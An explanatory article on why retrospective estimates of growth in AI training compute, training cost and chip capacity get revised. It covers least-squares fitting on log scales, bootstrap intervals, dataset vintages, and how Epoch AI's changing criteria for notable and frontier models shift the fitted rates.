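# Why retrospective estimates of AI input trends get revised

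## The series and how growth rates are fitted to them

People who study AI progress track its inputs: how much computation it takes to train each model, how much the training costs, and how much chip capacity exists. They usually reduce each series to a single growth rate, which forecasters then extend into the future. The published rates keep changing. Some change is expected as each year adds new data, but the rates for years long past change too.

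The best-known case concerns training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. According to OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since about 2012. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) put the doubling time since 2012 at 5.7 months. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute about 200,000-fold and the second about 1,500-fold. The two teams estimated compute by much the same methods, but they counted different systems (15 in the first analysis, 91 in the second) and covered different years.

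### The series and their keepers

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, took 2e25 FLOP, meaning 2 × 10^25. Researchers normally count only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

Most of the figures now in circulation come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021 that publishes separate datasets on models, chip sales, chip owners, computing clusters and data centers. Epoch AI says its database of models began as the dataset behind the 2022 paper, which had 123 systems. On 13 June 2026 the database had 3,545, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the page that sets out what it covers. An automated search looks for new models every week, and staff add others by hand.

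A separate series tracks cost. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016. They amortized the price of the chips, spreading it over the chips' working life instead of charging it all to one model.

For hardware, Epoch AI estimates the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. It often states capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of 29 October 2026. The total stock of chips in use can grow at a different rate.

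The reference point for training compute is Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, roughly the largest of their day, has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

### Fitting a growth rate

If compute grows by the same factor every year, a plot of compute against time curves upward ever more steeply, but a plot of its logarithm is a straight line. So the analyst takes the base-10 logarithm of each model's compute, sets it against the model's release date, and fits the line

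log₁₀ C = a + b·t

by least squares, choosing a and b so that the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. Working in logarithms also means that an estimate twice too high counts as much as one twice too low. In raw FLOP a few giant models would decide everything.

The slope b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) a year. The quantity grows by a factor of 10^b each year, and its doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀ 2 / b, or about 3.61 / b. A quantity that doubles every 3.4 months doubles 3.53 times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^3.53, or about 11.5, each year. One that doubles every 5.7 months doubles 2.1 times a year and grows 4.3x. Since log₁₀ 5 is 0.70, growth of 5x a year is 0.70 OOM a year, and the doubling time is 3.61 / 0.70, or 5.2 months.

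| Series | Doubling time | Growth a year | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 2018 analysis | 3.4 months | 11.5x | 1.06 |
| Training compute since 2012, 2022 paper | 5.7 months | 4.3x | 0.63 |
| Frontier language models since 2020, dashboard of November 2026 | 5.2 months | 5x | 0.70 |
| Training cost, same dashboard | 6.6 months | 3.5x | 0.54 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter since 2024, same dashboard | 9 months | 2.5x | 0.40 |

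Some estimates appear to disagree only because of rounding or a different start year. Later writers cite the 2022 paper as finding growth of 4x, 4.3x or 4.4x a year. The 4x figure comes from rounding the doubling time to six months, 4.3x is the fit from 2012, and 4.4x is the fit from 2010. OpenAI's 2018 trend also appears with three doubling times that differ only by rounding: 3.4 months on OpenAI's page now, 3.5 months in the copy reproduced by the research group AI Impacts, and 3.6 months if calculated from OpenAI's description of the trend as roughly a factor of 10 each year.

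Analysts usually use the bootstrap to put an interval around a fitted slope. They draw n models at random from a list of n, putting each back after drawing it, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. They fit the line to the models drawn, record the slope, and repeat this many times. The spread of the slopes shows how much the result depends on which models happened to be in the original list. Sevilla and colleagues did this 1,000 times. In each round they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two, because two ways of estimating the same model's compute had differed by about that much. Their 95% interval for the doubling time since 2012 ran from 4.9 to 6.7 months.

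Epoch AI's page about notable models since 2010 uses a shorter method, calculating the interval from the standard error of the slope. Its fit to 428 models gives growth of 4.7x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. Confidence levels vary between publications, so the widths of their intervals are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's analysis of what drives compute growth reports an 80% interval of 3.74x to 4.62x, taken from the 10th and 90th percentiles of 500 bootstrap rounds, and a 95% interval would be wider.

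None of these intervals allows for a bias that the estimates share. If every value in the database were too low by the same factor, the fitted line would shift down but its slope would not change. If only the values for recent models were too low, the slope would be too shallow, and resampling would not reveal the error. The 2022 bootstrap adds independent noise, which mostly averages out. The page on notable models states that it assumes its compute estimates are unbiased. A later revision can therefore fall well outside an earlier interval even if that interval was computed correctly.

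### What one changed value does to the slope

Write yᵢ for the logarithm of model i's compute, tᵢ for its release date, and t̄ and ȳ for the averages. The least-squares slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

The deviations tᵢ − t̄ add up to zero, so the ȳ in the numerator drops out and b is simply a weighted sum of the yᵢ. Now suppose that someone re-estimates model k and its log compute changes by δ. Only one term of the sum changes, and the slope changes by

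Δb = (tₖ − t̄)·δ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Raising a point at the average date lifts the whole fitted line without changing its slope. Raising a later point makes the slope steeper, and raising an earlier one makes it shallower. The change in slope is proportional to the point's distance from the average date, divided by the sum of all the models' squared distances from that date. Revising one point therefore changes the slope less when the sample is large and covers a long period.

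AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017, makes a good test because its recorded compute values differ by a factor of at least 150, or 2.2 OOM. An Epoch AI article on large-scale models put it above 1e23 FLOP, while the table on the page about notable models lists 6.5e20. Here are six systems from that table, about a year apart, with how much a line fitted to all six would change if that system's value were ten times higher.

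| System | Date | FLOP | Years from average date | Change in slope if ten times higher (OOM a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Sep 2012 | 4.7e17 | −2.5 | −0.14 |
| Visualizing CNNs | Nov 2013 | 5.3e17 | −1.4 | −0.08 |
| Seq2Seq LSTM | Sep 2014 | 5.6e19 | −0.6 | −0.03 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Oct 2015 | 3.8e20 | +0.5 | +0.03 |
| GNMT | Sep 2016 | 6.6e21 | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | 6.5e20 | +2.5 | +0.15 |

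The line through these values has a slope of 0.81 OOM a year, which is a doubling time of 4.4 months. Changing AlphaGo Zero's value to 1e23 raises the slope to 1.13 and shortens the doubling time to 3.2 months. The same correction to AlphaGo Fan, which is near the middle, would have shortened the doubling time only to 4.1 months. Six hand-picked systems are no basis for a growth rate, but the 2018 analysis had only fifteen, so the example is more realistic than it may look.

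In the full table, the average release date is late 2020, and the squared deviations from it sum to roughly 5,500, compared with 17 for the six systems. AlphaGo Zero is now three years before the average, so restoring its higher value would flatten the line, whereas it would steepen the line fitted to the six systems. The change would be about 0.001 OOM a year, which is too small to notice.

That page opens by giving the growth rate as 4.4x a year, but its results table gives 4.7x, a difference of 0.029 orders of magnitude a year. It would take about two dozen corrections the size of AlphaGo Zero's, all in the same direction, to produce that difference. More likely, the opening sentence and the table come from different updates of the data.

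### Vintages and the causes of revision

A vintage is a series as it stood on a particular date. Economists use the term for statistics such as GDP, which agencies revise for years after first publishing them. Epoch AI's database has many vintages because the downloadable file changes daily, according to its documentation, *Data on AI Models* (2025). Anyone who fits a line to the data should note the download date. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records changes to definitions, scope and layout, so tracing the history of a single model's value means comparing saved copies of the file.

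The estimated growth rate of training compute for notable models since 2010 has changed with each vintage of the data. The 2022 estimate was 4.4x a year, based on 98 compute estimates. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was 4.1x, based on 333, and the current table gives 4.7x, based on 428. Several things can change the rate, and they can all happen between one vintage and the next.

- New models enter the data. If the additions were smaller than average in every period alike, the line would only drop. Sevilla and colleagues pointed out that this is unlikely, because obscure recent papers are easier to find than obscure old ones. The order of arrival matters too: Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, while lesser ones can take months, so the newest end of the series probably starts out too high and sinks as the small models come in.
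- Models already in the data move into or out of the group that the analyst counts, as when Epoch AI asks for over 5,000 citations where it used to ask for 1,000.
- Someone re-estimates a model's compute. The room for this is large: Epoch AI grades its records as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, and even the middle grade allows a δ of one whole order of magnitude.
- The analyst fits a different line to the same points, by starting in another year, dropping outliers or letting the line bend.
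- The measured quantity itself changes. In November 2026 Epoch AI brought in a new index of capacity for inference, the running of trained models, which takes account of memory and of communication between chips as well as raw speed; the report appears in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The capacity to run AI agents, measured with this index, grew 4.6x in a year in which plain computing capacity grew 2.6x.

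All of these change the estimates for past dates, whereas a real change in growth can show up within a single vintage. In the November 2026 dashboard, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 set off a surge. Both rates come from the same version of the data, so the slowdown is an estimate of change in the chip market rather than the result of a revision. That estimate may still turn out to be wrong.

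When the two rates come from different versions of the dataset, fitting the new data over the old period first separates the effect of revisions from the effect of added years. Any difference between that fit and the rate published at the time comes from revisions. Any further change when the period is extended to the present comes from the added years. The 2024 update allows a rough version of this comparison. It estimates growth in the two years since February 2022 at 4.4x a year, the same rate the 2022 paper found for 2010 to 2022. The fall from 4.4x to 4.1x therefore looks more like the result of revisions to the earlier data than a slowdown, but the evidence is thin because the 90% interval for those two years runs from 1.5x to 11.8x.

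The change in estimated training cost growth is harder to explain. Cottier and colleagues found that training cost grew 2.4x a year, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x, and the dashboard's current estimate of 3.5x lies outside that interval. Developers may well have begun to raise their spending faster after 2024, but the two figures may also cover different models, years or cost items. The size of any real acceleration will remain unknown until someone applies the current method to the original period.

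## Which models count as notable

Epoch AI's oldest growth rate for training compute, which began with the 2022 paper, covers only notable models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's database contained 3,731 models, of which 1,128 met at least one criterion for notability. The criteria have changed since 2022, and a model can also meet an unchanged criterion years after its release. The series counts each model at its release date, so adding or removing older models changes the figures for past years.

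### The criteria since 2022

Sevilla and colleagues chose mainly papers that advanced the state of the art, meaning that the system did some task better than any before it. Each system had to meet one of four further criteria, such as having more than 1,000 citations. By early 2024, a state-of-the-art result on a recognized benchmark was enough by itself, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*. The last column below comes from Epoch AI's online page on inclusion as it stood in June 2026.

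| Criterion | 2022 paper | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art | Expected of every system | Enough by itself | Enough by itself |
| Citations | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Use | Deployed in a notable context | Significant use | Over one million monthly users |
| History | Historical importance | Historical relevance | Historical significance |
| Training cost | None | None | Over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the costliest model to date if that is more |
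| Staff judgement | For systems from 2020 on | Not listed | Any model at least as notable as the rest |

Small models are most likely to qualify as notable under the state-of-the-art criterion, because it does not depend on compute. A benchmark counts as recognized if it has 100 citations, has ten submissions from at least three research groups, or was published at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can also accept other evidence, as they did for the weather model GraphCast. They compare a model with what existed when it came out, so it stays notable after later models beat it.

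Historical significance is mostly visible in hindsight. Epoch AI looks for evidence of it in textbooks, reviews and the citations in papers on later notable models, and accepts systems that performed worse than their rivals but influenced later work. Staff can also use their discretion to include models that meet no other criterion, such as one that is unusually cheap for what it does.

When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most compute, and in early 2024 it left the smaller versions out of statistical analysis. If developers release such families more often now than in 2012, this rule raises the recent end of the series more than the early end.

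In May 2024, Epoch AI listed four criteria for notability, and cost was not among them. It had added high training costs by 22 October, when staff last updated its *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024). It may have done so on 19 June, when it restructured its documentation for the launch of a new data page.

The increase in the citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000 is harder to date. It happened after May 2024 and no later than June 2026. The FAQ on Epoch AI's data page gave the figure as 1,000 in September 2025, but this is weak evidence that the change came later, because the FAQ gave the same figure in July and November 2026, after the inclusion page had moved to 5,000. The changelog had three entries in May 2026, and none of them mentions citations. The 1% clause in the cost criterion is also hard to date, because the FAQ gives only the flat million dollars.

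### Models that become notable late

A paper needs years to collect 1,000 citations, let alone 5,000. Sevilla and colleagues said that they could not apply their criteria properly to systems from 2020 onward and used "a subjective selection" instead. As those systems age, citation counts can replace judgement. In October 2023 staff searched the database for notable systems they had missed, and in early 2024 a script fetched new citation counts on the first day of each month. A 2019 paper that passes the threshold in 2026 adds a data point for 2019.

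The newly released models that experts select as notable probably differ in size from the ones other researchers later cite. Sevilla and colleagues thought that subjectively notable systems were more likely to be large, and that less-cited papers tended to involve cheaper experiments. The May 2024 data loosely fit this. Training compute for notable models grew 3.2x a year (90% interval 2.7x to 3.8x) from 2010 to June 2020, the period whose models had had the most time to accumulate citations. Extending the fit to May 2024 raised the rate to 4.1x. Selection explains at most part of the difference, because developers did spend much more on training after 2020.

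Counts of models show the turnover in membership more directly than growth rates do. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes an annual AI Index, which takes its figures on notable models from Epoch AI. For 2023, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 51 models from industry, 15 from academia and 21 from collaborations between the two, or 87 from these groups together. The total for 2023 was 105 in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and 119 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The two later editions can be compared year by year:

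| Data as of | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2025 | 32 | 28 | 50 | 58 | 51 | 72 | 54 | 75 | 86 | 105 | 61 | – |
| 12 February 2026 | 33 | 29 | 49 | 55 | 37 | 68 | 50 | 78 | 91 | 119 | 98 | 95 |
| Change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −3 | −14 | −4 | −4 | +3 | +5 | +14 | +37 | |

The count of notable models for 2024 rose by 60% in eleven months. On the first count, the number of notable models fell by 42% from 2023 to 2024, and Stanford HAI offered possible reasons for the decline: larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches. On the revised count, the number fell by 18%.

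National comparisons changed too. The 2025 edition listed 15 notable models from China and 40 from the United States for 2024. A year later, Stanford HAI reported 30 and 50 for 2025 and said that releases had declined in every major area. If both statements are correct, the revised 2024 counts must have been above 30 for China, more than double the original figure, and above 50 for the United States. Stanford HAI had warned in 2025 that Epoch AI's curation might overlook releases from countries that get less coverage, and had promised to work with Epoch AI on the problem.

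Both later editions explain in a footnote that such differences arise because Epoch AI keeps adding new and historic models. Stanford HAI also noted in 2025 that academic work can take years to gain recognition, which might be why Epoch AI had identified no notable academic models for 2024. Slow recognition cannot fully explain that result, because the first count for 2023 included 15 academic models that were just as new when counted. Epoch AI's criteria, or the way staff applied them, had probably changed between the two counts.

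Additions also cannot explain why the combined count for 2016 to 2020 fell from 285 models to 259. The higher citation threshold might explain it, because papers from those years are old enough to have passed 1,000 citations, and many will not have reached 5,000. If that is the cause, Epoch AI raised the threshold between March 2025 and February 2026. But more than half of the drop was in 2018 alone, and the counts for 2014 and 2015, which a higher threshold should also have reduced, each rose by one. Staff may instead have reclassified some models.

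### Selecting on cost

Citations are only loosely related to compute, but training cost is largely compute multiplied by a price. An analyst who chooses models by cost is therefore largely choosing them by compute, the quantity whose growth is being measured.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023, cost $1.10 million to train and used about 8e23 FLOP, so a million dollars bought roughly 7e23 FLOP at the time. The trend line Sevilla and colleagues fitted reached about 6e22 FLOP in early 2022, and at 4.4x a year it would have reached 5e23 by July 2023. A model that counted as notable only because it cost over a million dollars to train would thus have been above the trend line in 2023, and adding such models at the recent end of a series makes the slope steeper.

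A flat threshold of a million dollars would not keep routine models out for long. Stanford HAI reported in 2025 that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance was falling by 30% a year, so a million dollars buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. By mid-2025 it would have bought around 1.5e24 FLOP, while the same trend line had risen to nearly 1e25. Routine models well below the line would have qualified on cost and made the slope shallower. The 1% clause prevents this because, on similar hardware, 1% of the cost buys about 1% of the compute, so the threshold rises as fast as the largest training runs do.

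Because a model needs to meet only one criterion to count as notable, a stricter cost test removes only models that meet no other criterion. These are mostly cheap recent models, since cheap older ones have had time to collect citations. In an invented example, developers release one large model and one small model each year. The small model uses 1/200 of the large one's compute, and compute for both kinds grows exactly 4x a year.

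| Year | Large model (FLOP) | Cost | Small model (FLOP) | Cost | Threshold with 1% clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e25 | $50M | 5e22 | $0.25M | $1M |
| 2 | 4e25 | $125M | 2e23 | $0.63M | $1.25M |
| 3 | 1.6e26 | $310M | 8e23 | $1.6M | $3.1M |
| 4 | 6.4e26 | $780M | 3.2e24 | $3.9M | $7.8M |

Suppose the small models from years 1 and 2 have enough citations to count as notable, but those from years 3 and 4 do not yet. With a flat threshold of $1 million, the later two qualify on cost, so all eight models count and the fitted growth is 4x a year, which is correct. With the 1% clause, the later two drop out, and the line fitted to the remaining six has a slope of 1.05 OOM a year, or growth of 11x. The estimate falls to 7.4x once the small model from year 3 has enough citations, and returns to 4x once the one from year 4 does too. The estimate for the same four years has then fallen by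 almost two thirds, although no one has re-estimated any model's compute. The real series has hundreds of models, and small recent ones can enter as state of the art, so any such effect in it must be far weaker.

Selection can also make growth look slower than it was. In the 2022 data, the compute of unusually large models doubled every 10.7 months between 2016 and 2022, while that of the others doubled every 5.9 months. Favoring large models throughout that period would have lengthened the estimated doubling time, and Sevilla and colleagues expected their own preference for notable systems to have this effect. The slope becomes too steep when selection gets stricter toward the present, as in the example. Raising the citation threshold probably counteracts this, because it removes low-compute models from earlier years that had qualified through citations, which raises the early end of the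 trend line and makes the slope shallower.

The 1% clause is also ambiguous. Epoch AI compares a model's cost with that of the most expensive model "trained to date", which could mean up to the model's release or up to now. On the second reading, a model could stop meeting the criterion as more expensive models were trained. In 2025 Epoch AI wrote that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and 1% of that is more than Llama 2-70B's $1.10 million. Yet in November 2026 the documentation still listed training cost among the criteria that Llama 2-70B meets, so either the comparison stops at the release date or nobody has repeated it. Llama 2-70B also has nearly 17,000 citations, which would keep it in the series on either reading.

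### Are the changes in the growth rate more than noise?

The published growth rates for notable models since 2010 fell and then rose again:

| Vintage | Compute estimates | Growth a year | Interval | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 paper | 98 | 4.4x | 3.8x–5.3x (95%) | 0.64 |
| May 2024 | 333 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x (90%) | 0.62 |
| September 2025 | not stated | 4.4x | not stated | 0.64 |
| Current table | 428 | 4.7x | 4.3x–5.2x (90%) | 0.67 |

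The 4.4x that still opens the page with the current table is probably left over from the 2025 vintage.

Rounding makes estimates published at different times look further apart than they are. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index reported, citing Epoch AI, that the training compute of notable models was doubling roughly every five months. In September 2025, Epoch AI's own page said "roughly every six months". Doubling times of exactly five and six months would mean growth of 5.3x and 4x a year. Growth of about 4.5x a year corresponds to a doubling time of 5.5 months, which can be rounded to either five or six.

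All the intervals overlap, and it would be easy to conclude that nothing has changed. But that comparison treats the samples as independent, and they are not. Most of the 98 models from 2022 are presumably among the 333 from 2024, and most of those among the current 428. Models that two samples share push both slopes in the same direction, so chance alone should make the slopes differ by less than their intervals suggest. If the old sample lies wholly within the new one, and all the models scatter independently and equally around a single line, then

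Var(b_old − b_new) = Var(b_old) − Var(b_new)

The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.037 OOM a year for 2022, 0.030 for 2024 and 0.025 for the current table. Between 2022 and 2024, chance would typically change the slope by about 0.021. The slope changed by 0.027, so the larger sample is enough to explain the fall from 4.4x to 4.1x. Between 2024 and the current table, chance would typically change it by 0.017, but it changed by 0.055, more than three times as much. The calculation is rough because the published intervals are rounded and the database no longer includes some models, but the rise from 4.1x to 4.7x is still hard to attribute to chance in which models were added.

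The steeper slope could come from faster growth since May 2024, from revised compute estimates, or from the cost criterion, which was added in the same period and favours large recent models. The higher citation threshold is a less likely cause, since it should have made the slope shallower. The effect of the cost criterion is the easiest to check, because Epoch AI records which criteria each model meets. An analyst can leave out the models that qualify on cost alone and fit the line again.

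## Which models count as frontier

Many notable models are far smaller than the largest of their time, so the growth rate for all notable models is a poor guide to the size of the next record training run. A forecaster needs a growth rate for frontier models alone, which requires a rule for deciding which models were at the frontier on each past date. Researchers have used several such rules since 2022, and two of them give growth of 3.7x and 5.3x a year on the same data.

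### The competing rules

Sevilla and colleagues looked for models with exceptionally high compute for their time, which they called large-scale. They compared each model with the others released within about two years of it, using a Z-score:

Z = (log₁₀ C − m) / s

A model's Z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the log of its training compute exceeds the mean for its contemporaries. Models from 2016 or later counted as large-scale if their Z-score was at least 0.76. If the standard deviation were 1.5 orders of magnitude, for example, a model would need about 14 times the compute of a typical contemporary. In the 2022 data, 19 of the 79 models since 2016 met the threshold.

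The team first picked out the large-scale models by looking at the plot, then found a threshold, 0.76, that gave the same selection. The value has no theoretical basis. They named thirteen models, including DALL-E and OpenAI Five, that could reasonably have gone on either side of the threshold.

The same paper also tried counting only record-setters, the models that used more compute than any earlier model. It warned against fitting growth rates to these models, because outliers dominate the set. Seven models set records between 2016 and 2022. Without the Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the number rises to nine, because later models no longer have to exceed their compute.

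In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) used a looser version of this rule, keeping every model with at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. Epoch AI later described this as "within 10%" of the record, which would be a far stricter test. A model with half the record compute would fail it but pass Lohn's. An outlier still has a large effect under Lohn's rule, because one huge model raises the threshold for every model after it.

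In 2024 Epoch AI switched to a running top ten, which counts a model as frontier if, at its release, it was among the ten largest so far by training compute. Cottier and colleagues chose the models for their cost series in the same way, mainly because the result depends on whether the dataset contains the largest models, not on how many small ones it has.

| Rule | A model counts if it | What sets the bar |
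|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, 2022 | Has a Z-score of at least 0.76 | All models from about the same time |
| Record-setting, 2022 | Used more compute than any earlier model | The largest earlier model |
| Lohn, 2023 | Used at least 10% of the record | The largest earlier model |
| Top ten, 2024 | Was among the ten largest at release | The tenth-largest model so far |
| Top five, 2026 | Was among the five largest at release | The fifth-largest model so far |

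In 2026, Epoch AI narrowed its definition of a frontier model from the top ten to the top five. Its documentation still said ten on 19 June, when the database had about 3,550 models, but the data page said five by the time the database had passed 3,600. In November, 138 of the 3,731 models counted as frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Records* page. The growth rates published in 2024 all use the top ten.

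### One dataset, two growth rates

When Epoch AI changed its definition of frontier models in 2024, it also applied the old definition to the new data. The three rates below all cover 2010 to May 2024 and use the same version of the dataset.

| Models | Growth a year | 90% interval | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, by the 2022 rule | 3.7x | 3.4x–4.0x | 0.57 |
| All notable models | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x | 0.62 |
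| Running top ten | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x | 0.72 |

The first and last rates use the same dataset, years and estimates, so the whole difference comes from the definition of a frontier model. Over five years, growth of 3.7x a year multiplies compute by about 700, while growth of 5.3x a year multiplies it by about 4,200. Compute for the largest models grew more slowly than for notable models in general under the old definition, but faster under the new one.

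The old rule probably gives a low growth rate because its bar depends on the average model. If typical models grow 4x a year and their spread stays the same, the bar also rises 4x a year, no matter how fast the largest models grow. Many of the selected models are close to the bar, so they pull the fitted slope toward the bar's growth rate. Cottier and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried selecting the 20% of models furthest above the overall compute trend. This rule excluded many earlier models and gave a flatter cost trend than the alternatives.

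The database also has many more models from recent years, and this affects the two rules in opposite ways. In an invented example, the largest model's compute grows 5x a year for ten years. Developers release four models in the first year and sixteen in the last, and in both years the models' compute is spread evenly over the three orders of magnitude below the largest. The table shows how far the average selected model's compute is below the largest model's.

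| | Largest quarter of models | Largest four models |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0 OOM | 1.5 OOM |
| Last year | 0.3 OOM | 0.3 OOM |
| Apparent growth a year | 4.7x | 6.6x |

Defining the frontier as a fixed share of models, as a Z-score roughly does, makes growth look too slow, because the selection reaches further down the ranking as the number of models rises. Growth looks too fast if the frontier is instead a fixed number of models, because the selection then includes nearly every model from the early years, when there were few.

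Sparse early data could therefore have inflated the 5.3x rate, but the effect appears to be small. If it were large, a longer list should give a noticeably higher rate, because a top twenty reaches further down among the early models. Epoch AI fitted the slope for every cut-off from five to twenty, and the rates ranged only from 5.15x to 5.44x, with 5.32x for the top five and 5.43x for the top twenty. Most of the gap between 3.7x and 5.3x probably arises because the old rule's estimate was too low.

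In these results, the type of rule also affects the slope far more than the cut-off does. The highest of the sixteen slopes is 0.024 OOM a year above the lowest, while switching from the old rule to the new one adds 0.156. The sixteen slopes are similar partly because every model in the top five is also in the top twenty. The Z-score rule is also fairly stable. When Sevilla and colleagues lowered its threshold from 0.76 to 0.54, the number of large-scale models rose from 20 to 32, but the doubling time lengthened only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

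In a later analysis of top-ten models since 2018, Epoch AI again found no significant change in the slope when it used the top five or top fifteen instead. The recent move to a top five should therefore have changed the growth rate very little.

Extrapolating a stable growth rate can still give a poor forecast. Among models released from 2010 to June 2020, training compute grew 6.9x a year for the running top ten and 3.2x a year for notable models. GPT-3, released in mid-2020, took 3e23 FLOP. Extending the top-ten rate from there to March 2023 puts GPT-4 at about 7e25 FLOP, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of 2e25. Extending the rate for notable models gives about 8e24, less than half the estimate. By that estimate, training compute grew about 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a rate between those of the two groups.

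### The Large-Scale Era

Using the 2022 rule, Sevilla and colleagues divided the history of AI into three eras, the last of which they called the Large-Scale Era. It began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, as companies started to spend far more on a few models than earlier trends implied. The compute of these models started two to three orders of magnitude above the older trend but doubled more slowly, about every ten months compared with about every six months for other models.

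Some evidence supported a separate class of models. Outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million and that of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, at $12 million, though both figures are rough. A single fast trend also fitted badly after 2017, since GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, released almost three years earlier.

The two fitted lines could not both continue. The line for large-scale models was about 1,300 times higher than the line for the rest at the start of 2016, but only 30 times higher by early 2022. At that pace the lines would cross in about 2027, and ordinary models would overtake the group defined as the largest. Either the large-scale models' ten-month doubling was temporary, or the division into two groups was partly an artifact.

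Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were not confident in the distinction and that the slower growth might be noise. For the 19 large-scale models since 2016, the 95% interval for the doubling time was 7.9 to 25.6 months. They suggested four possible causes if the slowdown was real: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building very large computing clusters, budget limits, and large models that companies had kept secret.

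In 2024, Epoch AI stopped treating the largest models as a separate category. It restated the ten-month doubling as growth of 2.3x a year, and found that the running top ten had grown 4.2x a year since about 2018 (90% interval 3.6x to 4.9x). That is slower than the top ten grew before 2018, so some slowdown remains under the new definition. It is also about the rate for notable models in general, which leaves little reason to give the largest models their own slower trend. It is unclear how much of the rise from 2.3x to 4.2x comes from the new definition, because the two rates also cover different years and use different versions of the data.

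Epoch AI now uses the term "large-scale" differently, for any model trained with more than 1e23 FLOP, a fixed threshold that some AI regulations also use. Only two models were above it in 2020, but more than 40 of those released in 2023 were. Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, used about 5,000 times the threshold. This group is unsuitable for measuring frontier growth because more ordinary models pass the threshold each year.

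### Single fields and companies

Restricting the data to one field or developer can change the growth rate even more than the choice of rule does. The rates in the table are from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, and each period ends in May 2024 unless otherwise noted.

| Models | Period | Growth a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x–12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | From June 2017 | 10.0x | 8.3x–12.0x |
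| Ten largest language models | From mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x |
| OpenAI's flagship GPT models | Five models | 10.9x | 4.0x–62.6x |
| OpenAI's top models | From August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x–10.2x |
| Google DeepMind's top models | From July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x–6.1x |
| Meta AI's top models | From July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x–10.1x |

The intervals are nominally 90%, but Epoch AI labels those for Meta AI and for language models since mid-2020 as 80% in one place and 90% in another.

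Language models grew so fast because they were catching up. In 2017 they used much less compute than the largest game-playing systems, and they reached the frontier around the time of GPT-3. Once the largest language models were also the largest models of any kind, they could grow only as fast as the frontier. The effect remains among the ten largest language models, which grew 10.0x a year over the whole period. Their rate falls to 5.0x a year only when the fit begins in mid-2020, or to 6.7x if the fit also allows a sudden jump in compute. The mid-2020 date is uncertain, with a 90% interval from April 2019 to December 2021.

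This matters for the growth estimate of 5x a year on Epoch AI's dashboard, which covers the five largest language models since 2020. Starting in 2020 leaves out most of the catch-up period. A fit to the same kind of models from 2017 would probably be steeper, and readers could mistake the steeper slope for faster growth at the frontier.

OpenAI's flagship GPT models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Their growth rate is about twice that of the company's top models as a whole, which Epoch AI defined as those that were at some point among OpenAI's ten largest. Much of the difference arises because the GPT series began with small models. The last step, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, was in line with the rest of the field. The confidence interval on the GPT growth rate is wide, from 4.0x to 62.6x, because the series has only five models. Each bootstrap sample includes on average only about 3.4 different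 models, and the slope of a line through so few points varies widely. Lohn used the same series as evidence of a slowdown, because the time between successive models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000.

### Why past frontiers keep changing

Even if Epoch AI never changes its definition again, the list of past frontier models will change. A running top ten ranks each model against everything released before it, so finding one large model late can remove several later models from the list. Suppose only the top three count, and the three largest models so far used 10, 8 and 6 units of compute. A new model with 7 units qualifies, and so does the next one, with 7.5. If staff later find a model with 9 units that came out before both, neither still qualifies.

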